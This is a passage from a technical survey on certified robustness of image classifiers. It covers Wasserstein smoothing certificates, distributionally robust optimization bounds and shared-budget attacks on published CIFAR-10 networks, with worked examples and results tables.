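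The certificate is also weaker than it needs to be. Its condition assumes that the leading label's probability shrinks by the full factor while the rest grows by the full factor. Both cannot usually happen, since the probabilities must add up to 1. It is enough to bound the combined probability of all the other labels, which starts at $1-p$ and grows by at most $e^{\sqrt2r/\sigma}$. The leading label keeps its majority as long as this stays below one half. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the resulting $\ell_1$ radius, which for flows and straight-line distances becomes

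$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{2}\log\frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the formula gives 0.0196 instead of 0.0115. Applying it to Levine and Feizi's measurements requires no new training or sampling, and raises the median from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10.

If the stronger attack reduced the smoothed classifier's attacked radius by the same proportion as the ordinary network's, the two corrections together would shrink the gap from a factor of 100 to somewhat under 20, which is still wide. Even the improved certificate on photographs covers only invisible changes.

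### Certificates without smoothing

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* uses the same flows with a conventional verifier. It fixes a reference image $R$ and represents every other image by a flow from $R$. Applying a flow is linear, so $\Delta(R,\delta)=R+A\delta$ for a fixed matrix $A$. If the first layer of a network computes $W_1x+b_1$, where $W_1$ here is the weight matrix, a new first layer with weights $W_1A$ and bias $W_1R+b_1$ computes the same output from the flow. Any method that can verify a network against $\ell_1$ changes can then certify it against movements of brightness.

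This also avoids the obstacle that Wong and colleagues described. The new first layer's weight for a border is the difference between the original weights of the two pixels it separates. Within a flow radius $\epsilon$, a first-layer unit can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest such difference. So the verifier can compute useful ranges for the first layer directly from the flow limit, without using the uninformative ranges for single pixels.

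The basic method certifies robustness against more flows than necessary, because many flows produce negative pixel values, which no valid image has. Adding the constraint $A\delta+R\ge0$ excludes these flows, and for one linear classifier it increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. With a complete verifier, which finds a proof whenever one exists, the constrained version gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

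The experiments used FROWN, an incomplete verifier, on 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network. The choice of reference image hardly affected the average certified radius, but the best choice varied from image to image. Since each certificate is valid on its own, one can try several references and keep the largest radius. The resulting radii were about four times those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy.

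That comparison may be too favourable, because the framework measures distance along rows and columns, Levine and Feizi's results use straight-line distances, and the paper does not mention converting between them. Without a conversion, the real factor would be as low as 2.8. The method also scales badly with network depth, whereas the smoothing guarantee applies to any type of classifier. Smoothing is therefore still more practical for deep photograph classifiers.

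### Better noise, and signals in one dimension

Flow smoothing uses an $\ell_1$ certificate, so progress on $\ell_1$ robustness can improve it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) studies which noise distribution gives the largest radius for a given threat. For $\ell_1$ changes and images whose leading label has probability near one half, the best choice is noise with cube-shaped level sets, such as uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

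Uniform noise can replace Laplace noise in the flow construction without further changes. The straight-line radius would be $\lambda(2p-1)/\sqrt2$. At equal standard deviation, this radius is larger than the improved Laplace radius when $p=0.9$ ($0.98\sigma$ against $0.80\sigma$) but smaller when $p=0.99$ ($1.20\sigma$ against $1.96\sigma$).

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, removed the randomness from $\ell_1$ certificates. Their method draws a threshold for each pixel and replaces the pixel's value by the midpoint of the interval on its side of the threshold. The network then receives different inputs for two images only if some pixel's threshold falls between their values at that pixel. The probability of this is at most their $\ell_1$ distance divided by $2\lambda$, even if all the thresholds depend on one random number. Image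 files have only 256 brightness levels, so a computer can check every case and compute an exact certificate with no 5 per cent chance of error. The certified $\ell_1$ radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were substantially larger than those of earlier methods.

Thresholds don't transfer directly to flows, because two flows that differ by a loop represent the same image but can produce different outputs. The smallest flow between two images therefore no longer limits how much the output can change. Added noise avoids this problem because the distribution of noisy copies is the same for every flow that represents the image.

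The deterministic method can still certify the image Wasserstein ball through the bound $\|x-x'\|_1\le2W_1$, as pixel noise did. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the pixel-transport radius is the $\ell_1$ radius divided by twice the image's total brightness. In the half-bright photograph, an $\ell_1$ radius of 1 gives a pixel-transport radius of 0.00033. An $\ell_1$ radius of about 0.69 would match the 2019 median for flow noise on CIFAR-10, so a strong $\ell_1$ certificate may be a better starting point on that dataset than the specialised method.

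In one dimension, every change has a unique flow and the factor of $\sqrt2$ between the two ground costs disappears. Wang and colleagues applied flow smoothing to electrocardiograms and reported certified accuracy of up to 100 per cent at radii below 0.01, with $\sigma=0.01$. But they estimated the label probabilities from 100 noisy copies and describe no confidence margin. Even if all 100 copies received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 0.012 at 95 per cent confidence, so their results at larger radii are estimates rather than certificates.

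## A certificate for the average loss under a shifted distribution

A flow-smoothing certificate covers one image at a time. Sinha and colleagues instead bound a classifier's average loss on any data distribution whose transport cost from the original is at most $\rho$. Infinitely many distributions meet this condition, so no one can check them individually. A duality formula replaces the search over distributions with a separate search around each available image.

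### The dual formula

For a reference distribution $Q$, the formula is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{Z_0\sim Q}\big[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport. An opponent who moves an example from $z_0$ to $z$ scores the loss at $z$ minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of the move, and $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the highest score available from $z_0$.

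A certificate only needs the right-hand side to be an upper bound, which has a short proof. Any distribution $P$ in the ball can be produced by a transport plan whose average cost is at most $\rho$. Wherever the plan moves an example from $z_0$ to $z$, the definition of $\phi_\gamma$ gives $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over the plan turns the left side into the expected loss under $P$ and the last term into at most $\gamma\rho$, so the bound holds for every $\gamma\ge 0$. It is harder to prove that the bound equals the worst-case expected loss at the best $\gamma$, and Sinha and colleagues take this part from earlier work by Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy.

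A one-dimensional case can be checked by hand. Let each example be a number $z$, let the loss be $\ell(z)=z$, and let the cost be $(z-z_0)^2$. The expression $z-\gamma(z-z_0)^2$ is largest at $z=z_0+\frac1{2\gamma}$, where it equals $z_0+\frac1{4\gamma}$. The bound is then the original average plus

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1{4\gamma},$$

which is smallest at $\gamma=\frac{1}{2\sqrt\rho}$, where it equals $\sqrt\rho$. With $\rho=0.04$, the best price is 2.5 and the worst distribution raises the average loss by 0.2. It does so by moving every example up by 0.2, at a cost of $0.2^2=0.04$ each. Other prices give valid but looser bounds: $\gamma=1$ allows an increase of 0.29, and $\gamma=5$ allows 0.25.

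Because the radius is a squared distance, quadrupling $\rho$ to 0.16 only doubles the added loss, to 0.4. If the radius were measured in plain distance $|z-z_0|$ instead, a radius of 0.04 would add 0.04 to the loss.

### Training at a fixed price

Finding the worst distribution for a given $\rho$ is intractable for a deep network, so Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty weight $\gamma$ and minimize the average of $\phi_\gamma$. This is a penalized version of adversarial training. They generate each perturbed example by gradient ascent on $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as usual, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

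The radius now comes out of the training instead of going into it. It is the average cost of the moves,

$$\hat\rho_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(z_i^*,Z_i\big),$$

where $z_i^*$ is the best destination for training example $Z_i$. At exactly this radius, the dual bound for the training set is equal to the worst-case loss.

The certificate depends on gradient ascent finding the highest point. If the function has several peaks, the ascent may stop on a lower one, and the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is then too small to serve as an upper bound. A smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$ guarantee a single peak. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Subtracting $\gamma\|z-z_0\|_2^2$ lowers the curvature by $2\gamma$ in every direction, so the function has only one peak once $2\gamma$ exceeds $L$. (Sinha and colleagues require $\gamma>L$ because they state the condition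 for costs with half as much curvature.) Networks of rectified linear units have kinks where the slope jumps, so no finite $L$ exists for them. Exponential linear units solve this problem by replacing the kink with a smooth curve.

A large $\gamma$ limits how much robustness the method can provide. At the peak, the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty, which gives

$$z^*-z_0=\frac{\nabla\ell(z^*)}{2\gamma}.$$

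If the gradient stays about the same, doubling the penalty on moving points halves the distance they move and cuts $\hat\rho_n$ to a quarter. The guarantee is therefore easiest to prove for small shifts.

The last step extends the bound from the training sample to the distribution $P_0$ that produced it. Because duality has already turned the worst case into an ordinary average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the data, the usual statistics of averages apply. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

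$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t),$$

and the error term $\epsilon_n(t)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The inequality holds for all settings of the network's parameters at once, so it also covers the network that training selects after seeing the data.

That generality makes the error term large. For a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ images, its main part grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 4 before any constants for a million parameters and 60,000 images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical use. They point out that one can also centre the ball on a test set. The bound then needs no error term, but it covers only shifts of those test images.

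A test set can also give a statement about $P_0$. Suppose the network and $\gamma$ are fixed before anyone looks at the 10,000 test images, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives $\epsilon_n = 0.012$ at 95 per cent confidence, however many parameters the network has.

### The certificate on handwritten digits

Sinha and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST with a small convolutional network that used exponential linear units. They set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average $\ell_2$ norm of a digit (9.21). The network classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered test digits correctly.

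They then compared the certificate with the loss that attacks reached on the test set. For each of several penalty weights, they perturbed the test digits with 15 steps of gradient ascent, then recorded the average squared distance the digits had moved and the resulting loss. Their graph covers radii up to $\rho=3.5$ and losses up to 2, and the attack loss does not exceed the certificate in that range. With the penalty weight fixed at 0.37, the certificate is linear in $\rho$ and rises by about 1.3 between radius 0 and radius 3.5. In a similar test on synthetic points in the plane, the certificate was almost tight near $\hat\rho_n$.

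A radius of 1 allows each digit to change, on average, by as much as turning one pixel from black to white. A change of the same size spread evenly over all 784 pixels would alter each by $1/28$, or 9 of the 255 brightness steps. The largest radius in the graph, 3.5, corresponds to a distance of 1.87, a fifth of the norm of an average digit.

The agreement is encouraging, but the plotted line is not a proof. It omits the error term $\epsilon_n(t)$, and at this penalty weight the penalized loss was strongly concave for only 98 per cent of the training digits, so gradient ascent may have missed the maximum for the rest. With half the penalty weight, concavity failed for more than 10 per cent of the data, and Sinha and colleagues describe their method in that range as a heuristic like the other methods. A better attack could also raise the attacked loss.

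The results are less encouraging when the penalty $\gamma$ is large enough for the proof to hold. They derived an upper limit on the curvature $L$ from the weights of each layer, and for an ordinary MNIST network this limit was about 2 million. Training with $\gamma=10^7$ satisfies the condition, but the perturbed digits are then practically identical to the originals. Under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.05, the resulting network misclassified 96.6 per cent of the test digits, compared with 96.5 per cent for ordinary training. With $\gamma=1$, far below the proven limit, the error was 11.2 per cent. Penalizing large weights lowered the limit to a few hundred, but the most heavily penalized networks misclassified about 12 per cent of unaltered digits. They found no setting that combined good accuracy, a $\gamma$ large enough for the proof and noticeable robustness.

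For a large photograph classifier, the curvature limit was too loose to use. The method was therefore applied to features that a fixed pretrained network extracted from photographs of 120 dog breeds, where a penalty of $10^5$ was well above the curvature limit of 822.5. The resulting certificate limits the loss when the features move by a given amount. To extend it to pixels, one must also know how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

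### Average loss and individual labels

The certificate bounds the average loss on every distribution in the ball, but a user who wants a bound on the error rate has to derive it from the bound on the loss.

The MNIST experiments use the logarithmic loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When the network misclassifies a digit, $p_y$ is at most one half and the loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. A certified loss of 0.1 therefore limits the error rate to about 14 per cent, while one above 0.69 gives no limit below 100 per cent. With $\gamma=0.37$, the value used for MNIST, the term $\gamma\rho$ alone passes 0.69 at $\rho\approx1.9$. Beyond that radius, a certificate with this $\gamma$ still bounds the loss but no longer guarantees that the network classifies any digit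 correctly.

The certificate for the average loss cannot be converted into a guarantee for a particular image. The squared distance between two MNIST images is at most 784, since each of the 784 pixels can change by at most 1. An opponent with $\rho=0.04$ can therefore replace one digit in 19,600 with any other image, keeping its label, and leave the rest unchanged. So for any given digit, the ball contains distributions in which an unrecognizable image has replaced it.

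### The ball as a margin for sampling error

So far $\rho$ has been the size of an unspecified change. People use the distributional ball for three purposes, and the right radius depends on the purpose.

The oldest purpose of Wasserstein balls in this literature is to guard against sampling error rather than distribution shift. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) study decisions made when the true distribution is known only through $n$ samples. A decision that looks best on one dataset often does worse on a second dataset from the same source, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. They draw a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution, wide enough to contain the true one with confidence $1-\beta$. If it does, the worst expected loss in the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss. A Kullback–Leibler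 ball around the empirical distribution can't contain a continuous true distribution, because every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to each training sample, whereas a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point.

For images, this ball shrinks extremely slowly as the data accumulate. At order 1, the distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least the average distance from a new image to its nearest training image, since all the probability has to travel to one training image or another. To bring nearly every new image within distance $r$ of a training image, $n$ balls of radius $r$ must fill the space. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$, so $r$ can only shrink like

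$$n^{-1/d}.$$

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this factor is $60{,}000^{-1/784}\approx0.99$. Going from one image to 60,000 therefore reduces the radius by little more than 1 per cent. Halving the radius would take $2^{784}$ times as many images, a number with 237 digits. A ball that contains the true distribution of digits with confidence would have to be so large that the worst-case average loss over it would be useless.

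Real images, however, do not fill the space. Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, while handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness, size and a limited number of other ways. If they occupied a set of 15 dimensions, the same covering argument would give a radius of $60{,}000^{-1/15}\approx0.48$ instead of 0.99. Halving that radius would still take about 33,000 times as many images. The argument also assumes that new images stay on the same low-dimensional set, but noise from a different camera would move them off it.

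The other reply is that the ball only has to produce a number at least as large as the true loss, which it can do without containing the true distribution. Suppose the loss is a fixed linear function of the image with a slope of length 1, and its standard deviation over the population is 1. By the earlier example, a ball of radius $\rho$ adds $\sqrt\rho$ to the average loss. The sampling error of an average over 60,000 images exceeds $1.645/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.0067$ in only 5 per cent of cases. Choosing $\sqrt\rho=0.0067$ is therefore enough, however many pixels an image has, although a ball that small would almost certainly miss the true distribution.

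The bound of Sinha and colleagues takes this direct approach, so its error term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the number of pixels. It depends instead on the complexity of the network, which is also a severe limitation for large networks. The second reply is still better, because it removes an obstacle that more data could never overcome, and because a held-out test set deals with much of what remains. It also lets $\rho$ represent an actual change in the data, since $\epsilon_n$ accounts for the finite sample in their inequality.

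### The ball as a description of changed conditions

When a hospital buys a new scanner, its population of images changes. Collecting more data from the old scanner reduces $\epsilon_n$ but not $\rho$, so someone has to specify how far the new images are from the old ones.

The transport cost between a batch of old images and a batch of new ones can be a poor estimate of the shift between scanners. Even two batches from the same scanner are far apart, just as a sample is far from its own distribution, so most of the measured distance may have nothing to do with the scanner. Paired images avoid this problem. If the hospital scans the same patients on both machines, matching each patient's two scans is a valid transport plan. Its average cost is therefore at least the true transport cost, and it can be estimated from a moderate number of patients.

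Even a perfectly measured radius may be far too large for the certificate. For example, if a digit 1 is drawn as a vertical bar 20 pixels high, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, a squared $\ell_2$ distance of 40. If every digit in the population shifted like this, matching each one to its original would give an average transport cost of 40, more than ten times the largest radius in the MNIST graph. The transport cost could be lower only if the population already contained similar digits in the shifted positions.

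The ball also includes many distributions that no change of conditions would produce. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out that the variety of distributions in an order-1 ball has a drawback the literature seldom discusses, and contrasts the order-1 ball with the order-infinity ball, where no example may move far. The changes caused by a new scanner are not chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so the worst case over the ball is likely to be pessimistic even when the radius is right.

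The best evidence on unplanned changes in the paper by Sinha and colleagues comes from a control task, not from images. They trained two agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps, one in the usual way and one with worst-case perturbations of each new state. Both managed practically all 400 steps in the original simulation. They then changed the physics without retraining, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials:

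| Change to the simulation | Usual training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 steps | 334.0 steps |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 steps | 398.5 steps |

The gains are large, and nobody designed these changes to fool the agents. But no certificate covers the changes, because nothing shows that the altered simulations lie within any particular radius. The experiment therefore supports the training method more than the guarantee.

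### The ball as a limit on an attacker

The third use assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and chooses the changes that hurt its performance most, so it is appropriate to take the worst distribution after the network is fixed. Here the radius describes what the attacker is able or willing to do, so it does not depend on the amount of data and cannot be measured from past images.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use the ball in this way and bound the error rate directly, without going through a smooth loss. Let $d(Z_0)$ be the transport cost of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on example $Z_0$, and zero if it is already wrong. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an opponent facing price $\gamma$ either pays $\gamma d(Z_0)$ to cause an error or leaves the example alone.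 The dual formula becomes

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\Pr_P[\text{error}]=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\epsilon+\mathbb E_Q\big[\max(0,\,1-\gamma\,d(Z_0))\big]\Big\}.$$

Both four-pixel images lay at a transport cost of about 1 from an error, and the budget was 0.9. With these values, the expression $0.9\gamma+\max(0,1-\gamma)$ is smallest at $\gamma=1$, where it equals 0.9. This matches the error rate of nearly 90 per cent for these images.

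The formula requires the exact distance $d(Z_0)$ for every example. This is easy to compute for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is the same hard problem that image certificates address. Any certified radius for an image is a lower bound on its $d$, provided the certificate uses the same cost. Substituting this radius for $d$ cannot lower the right-hand side, so it remains a valid upper bound.

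Ho-Nguyen and Wright also describe the classifier that minimizes this worst case. For a finite dataset and a small enough radius, it makes the fewest possible errors on the original data and, among all classifiers that do so, has the largest distance between its decision boundary and the nearest correctly classified example. This generalizes the maximum-margin rule behind support vector machines, a classical method for drawing a boundary between two classes. At larger radii, the best classifier maximizes the average distance to the boundary over a certain share of the most vulnerable examples. Both goals make sense against an attacker, who would start with the examples closest to the boundary.

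The weakness of this use is that the budget is shared across images, which allows a large change to one image if others are left untouched. An attacker who alters images usually has to keep each change small enough to escape notice, so the distributional certificate is valid but overcautious for such an attacker. It fits better when the attacker controls a stream of inputs and cares about the total effort or the overall error rate.

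### Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimization

All these uses require computing the worst case, which known methods can do only in certain cases. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) list four in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In the first, the space of examples is a finite list of points, which becomes unmanageable in high dimensions. In the second, the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the ball is centered on a sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had shown that this case reduces to a finite convex programme. The third covers generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. The fourth, the only one that fits deep networks, is the case of Sinha and colleagues, in which the loss is smooth and the radius is small enough for the penalized loss to be concave.

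Wang, Gao and Xie also object that when the ball is centered on a finite sample, the worst distribution typically consists of finitely many points, even if the real data vary continuously. They suspect that this guards against the wrong distributions and makes decisions too cautious.

Their remedy is to add an entropy term to the transport cost between the two data distributions:

$$W_\tau(\hat P,P)=\inf_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[c(Z_0,Z)]+\tau\,H\big(\pi\,|\,\hat P\otimes\nu\big)\Big\}.$$

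Here $\pi$ is a transport plan from the sample $\hat P$ to $P$, and $\nu$ is a reference measure, such as ordinary volume for continuous data. The relative entropy $H$ is large when the plan sends an example to a few precise destinations and smaller when it spreads the example out. The number $\tau$ sets the weight of this term.

In the dual formula, the change replaces the supremum $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ with a smoothed version,

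$$\gamma\tau\,\log\int\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)}{\gamma\tau}\Big)\,d\nu(z),$$

which approaches the supremum as $\tau$ goes to zero. An algorithm no longer has to find the highest point of a function with many peaks. It can estimate the integral by drawing random points near $z_0$, so the approach works for a much wider range of losses.

In the earlier example, with $\ell(z)=z$, squared cost, $\rho=0.04$, ordinary length as the reference and $\tau=0.01$, the smoothed formula again reduces to a minimum over $\gamma$, but with $\rho$ replaced by $\rho+\frac\tau2\log(\pi\tau)\approx0.023$, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The worst-case average loss therefore rises by about 0.15, compared with 0.2 for the Wasserstein ball, so a radius chosen for a Wasserstein ball does not carry over to a Sinkhorn ball. The worst distribution moves each sample point up by about 0.15 and spreads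 it into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

The requirement that examples spread out also limits which distributions the Sinkhorn ball contains. With ordinary volume as the reference, any dataset of finitely many altered images has infinite relative entropy, so it lies outside the ball. A certificate for the ball therefore does not formally cover an attacker who replaces each image with one chosen adversarial example. Smooth worst-case distributions are a more natural model of sampling error and changed conditions. The restriction disappears if the reference counts individual pixel settings, as it can for digital image files.

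This method and the projected Sinkhorn attack share only the use of entropy. The attack regularizes the movement of brightness between pixels as a computational shortcut, whereas Wang, Gao and Xie regularize the movement of probability between whole examples and make the entropy term part of the definition of their ball. The algorithms also differ. Wang, Gao and Xie explain that existing techniques for computing a Sinkhorn distance, such as the alternating updates, cannot solve their problem directly, so they use a form of stochastic gradient descent with slightly biased gradient estimates.

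In their experiments on inventory management, investment portfolios and adversarial classification, the Sinkhorn version did better on new data than ordinary training, Wasserstein balls and Kullback–Leibler balls, and was faster to compute. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that convergence proofs for the dual algorithms often assume a bounded loss, and that these algorithms yield the worst distribution only indirectly. Wang instead works with the original problem and samples from the worst distribution while optimizing the decision. The samples can then serve as stress tests that show users what kind of data produces the worst-case average loss.

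## Attacks that spread one budget over a whole test set

A certificate for shifted distributions gives an upper bound on the worst-case error, and an attack gives a lower bound. The attack constructs one shifted test set inside the distributional Wasserstein ball and counts the classifier's errors on it. At any finite Wasserstein order, the attacker can use less movement on images where the classifier is very easy or too hard to fool, and more on the others.

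### Five images and one radius

Suppose a classifier labels five test images correctly, and they lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 from the decision boundary. If no image may move further than a radius of 0.25, the attacker can fool only the first two, and accuracy falls to 60 per cent.

This attacker leaves most of the permitted movement unused. Five moves of 0.25 add up to 1.25, but fooling the first two images takes only 0.3. With a shared budget, the rest is available for other images. Let $d_i$ be the distance of image $i$ from the boundary, and $w_i$ the share of its probability that the attacker moves across. At order $p$, the attacker solves

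$$\max_{0\le w_i\le 1}\ \frac15\sum_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac15\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\,p}\le 0.25^p .$$

Each misclassified image adds the same amount to the error rate, so the best attack starts with the image that needs the smallest perturbation and continues in increasing order until the budget runs out. This is the fractional knapsack problem, to which Ho-Nguyen and Wright's formulation reduces for a finite test set. With five images and a radius of 0.25, the perturbation distances can sum to at most $5\times0.25=1.25$ at order 1, and their squares can sum to at most $5\times0.25^2=0.3125$ at order 2.

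| Distance | Order 1: cost | Order 1: budget left | Order 2: cost | Order 2: budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.3025 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.2625 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.1025 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | pays for 68.75% | 0.64 | pays for 16.0% |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | nothing left | 2.56 | nothing left |

At order 1, the attacker fools three images completely and has 0.55 of the budget left for a fourth that requires 0.8, which is enough to move $0.55/0.8=68.75$ per cent of its probability. The error rate is $3.6875/5=73.75$ per cent, so accuracy is 26.25 per cent. The dual formula gives the same error rate with a multiplier of 1.25 per unit of distance. At order 2, the remaining 0.1025 is enough to move only 16.0 per cent of the fourth image's probability, and accuracy is about 36.8 per cent. Squaring the distances makes long moves use disproportionately more of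 the budget, so the order-2 attacker causes fewer errors at the same radius.

Splitting an image means showing the altered version with some probability and the original otherwise. Without splitting, accuracy would be 40 per cent at both orders. Splitting makes a large difference here because there are only five images. The best plan needs to split at most one image, so with 10,000 test images splitting changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

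At order infinity, the constraint caps each image's change separately, so the worst accuracy over the ball equals ordinary per-image robust accuracy. As with the average loss, this holds if the ground cost of changing a label is infinite and the ground cost between images is the same norm that defines the per-image ball. If the ground cost of changing a label were 0.2, an attacker with a radius of 0.25 could reduce accuracy to zero by relabeling all five images, without changing any pixels.

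Two classifiers with the same per-image accuracy at one radius can differ greatly under a shared budget, because that accuracy doesn't show how far the surviving images are from the boundary. Suppose a second classifier has distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.26. A cap of 0.25 on each image again leaves 60 per cent accuracy. But fooling all five images uses 1.08 at order 1 and about 0.253 at order 2, both within budget, so accuracy falls to zero at either order.

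### Dividing the budget by gradients

Nobody knows the exact distances for a deep network, so an attack has to use something easier to compute. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the gradient of the loss. They believe theirs was the first attack for distributional threat models. Earlier papers used these models to motivate training methods but tested the trained networks with per-image attacks.

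Their threat models combine a Wasserstein order $p$ with an $\ell_r$ norm between images, where $p$ and $r$ are each either 2 or infinity. The value of $p$ determines how unevenly the attacker may divide movement among images, and $r$ does the same for the pixels within an image. The attacker cannot change labels, because doing so has infinite transport cost.

Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss on image $i$ rises per unit of distance in the steepest direction. This is the dual norm of the gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ ground cost, for example, it is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixel values. If the attacker moves each image by a small distance $s_i$, the average loss rises by about $\frac1n\sum_i s_ig_i$. The attacker wants to maximize this rise while keeping $\frac1n\sum_i s_i^p$ at or below $\delta^p$, where $\delta$ is the radius. Hölder's inequality gives the answer:

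$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad s_i=\delta\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

Here $V(\delta)$ is the worst average loss in the ball, $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$, and $o(\delta)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$. Bai and colleagues take this sensitivity formula from earlier work by Daniel Bartl and others.

Suppose two images have $g_1=1$ and $g_2=3$. At order infinity, $q=1$, both images move by $\delta$, and the average loss rises by $2\delta$. At order 2, $q=2$ and $\Upsilon=\sqrt{(1+9)/2}\approx2.24$. The first image moves by $0.45\delta$ and the second by $1.34\delta$, which raises the average loss by $2.24\delta$. The second image moves three times as far because its loss rises three times as fast per unit of movement.

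The full attack repeats such steps, usually 50 times. If the images together have moved too far, it shrinks all the perturbations by a common factor until they fit the budget. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance requires finding the best matching between original and altered images, so Bai and colleagues save computation by matching each image with its own altered version. This can only overstate the distance, so the altered dataset stays inside the ball. At order infinity with an $\ell_\infty$ ground cost, the method reduces to ordinary PGD.

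The choice of loss matters far more here than it does for per-image attacks. Cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, keeps rising after the network misclassifies an image, so the attack can waste budget on that image. The same problem affects the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Bai and colleagues therefore set the DLR loss to zero for every misclassified image, which removes its gradient so that the attack uses no more budget on it. They call the result ReDLR.

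### Published robust networks under a shared budget

Bai and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench, a public repository of classifiers that are robust to per-image attacks. All the tests used CIFAR-10. The per-image baseline was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

| Average over networks | Per-image AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, DLR | Order 2, ReDLR |
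|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ cost, radius 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$ cost, radius 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The worst accuracy at order 2 cannot be higher than the per-image figure, so the DLR attack failed when it left accuracy at 79 per cent. Average accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower under ReDLR than under AutoAttack.

Individual networks differed much more. The table lists five under their RobustBench names, all with an $\ell_\infty$ ground cost and a radius of 8/255.

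| Network | No attack | Per-image | Order 2, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better, WRN-70-16 | 93.26% | 70.69% | 55.17% |
| Gowal2021Improving, 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing, 70-16, extra data | 92.23% | 66.58% | 47.97% |
| Chen2020Adversarial | 86.04% | 51.56% | 29.66% |
| Andriushchenko2020Understanding | 79.85% | 43.93% | 37.86% |

The ranking changes at the top, where Wang2023Better has the highest per-image accuracy of the networks listed, 4.6 points ahead of Gowal2021Improving, but is 4.2 points behind it at order 2. This may be because more of its images lie just beyond 8/255, like those of the second classifier in the five-image example, or because the order-2 attack works better on some networks than on others.

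An order-2 attack with a radius of 4/255 reduced Wang2023Better's accuracy to 73.95 per cent, close to the 70.69 per cent left by a per-image attack with a radius of 8/255.

### A fast estimate that is only asymptotic

Attacking one network with 50 steps took between 1 and 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Bai and colleagues also derive a much faster lower bound on the worst accuracy. Let $A$ be accuracy on the original data, $A_\delta$ the worst accuracy in the ball, and $C$ and $W$ the average losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. If every newly misclassified image raises its loss from about $C$ to about $W$, then a limited rise in average loss allows only a limited number of new errors:

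$$A-A_\delta\ \le\ \frac{\delta\Upsilon}{W-C}+o(\delta).$$

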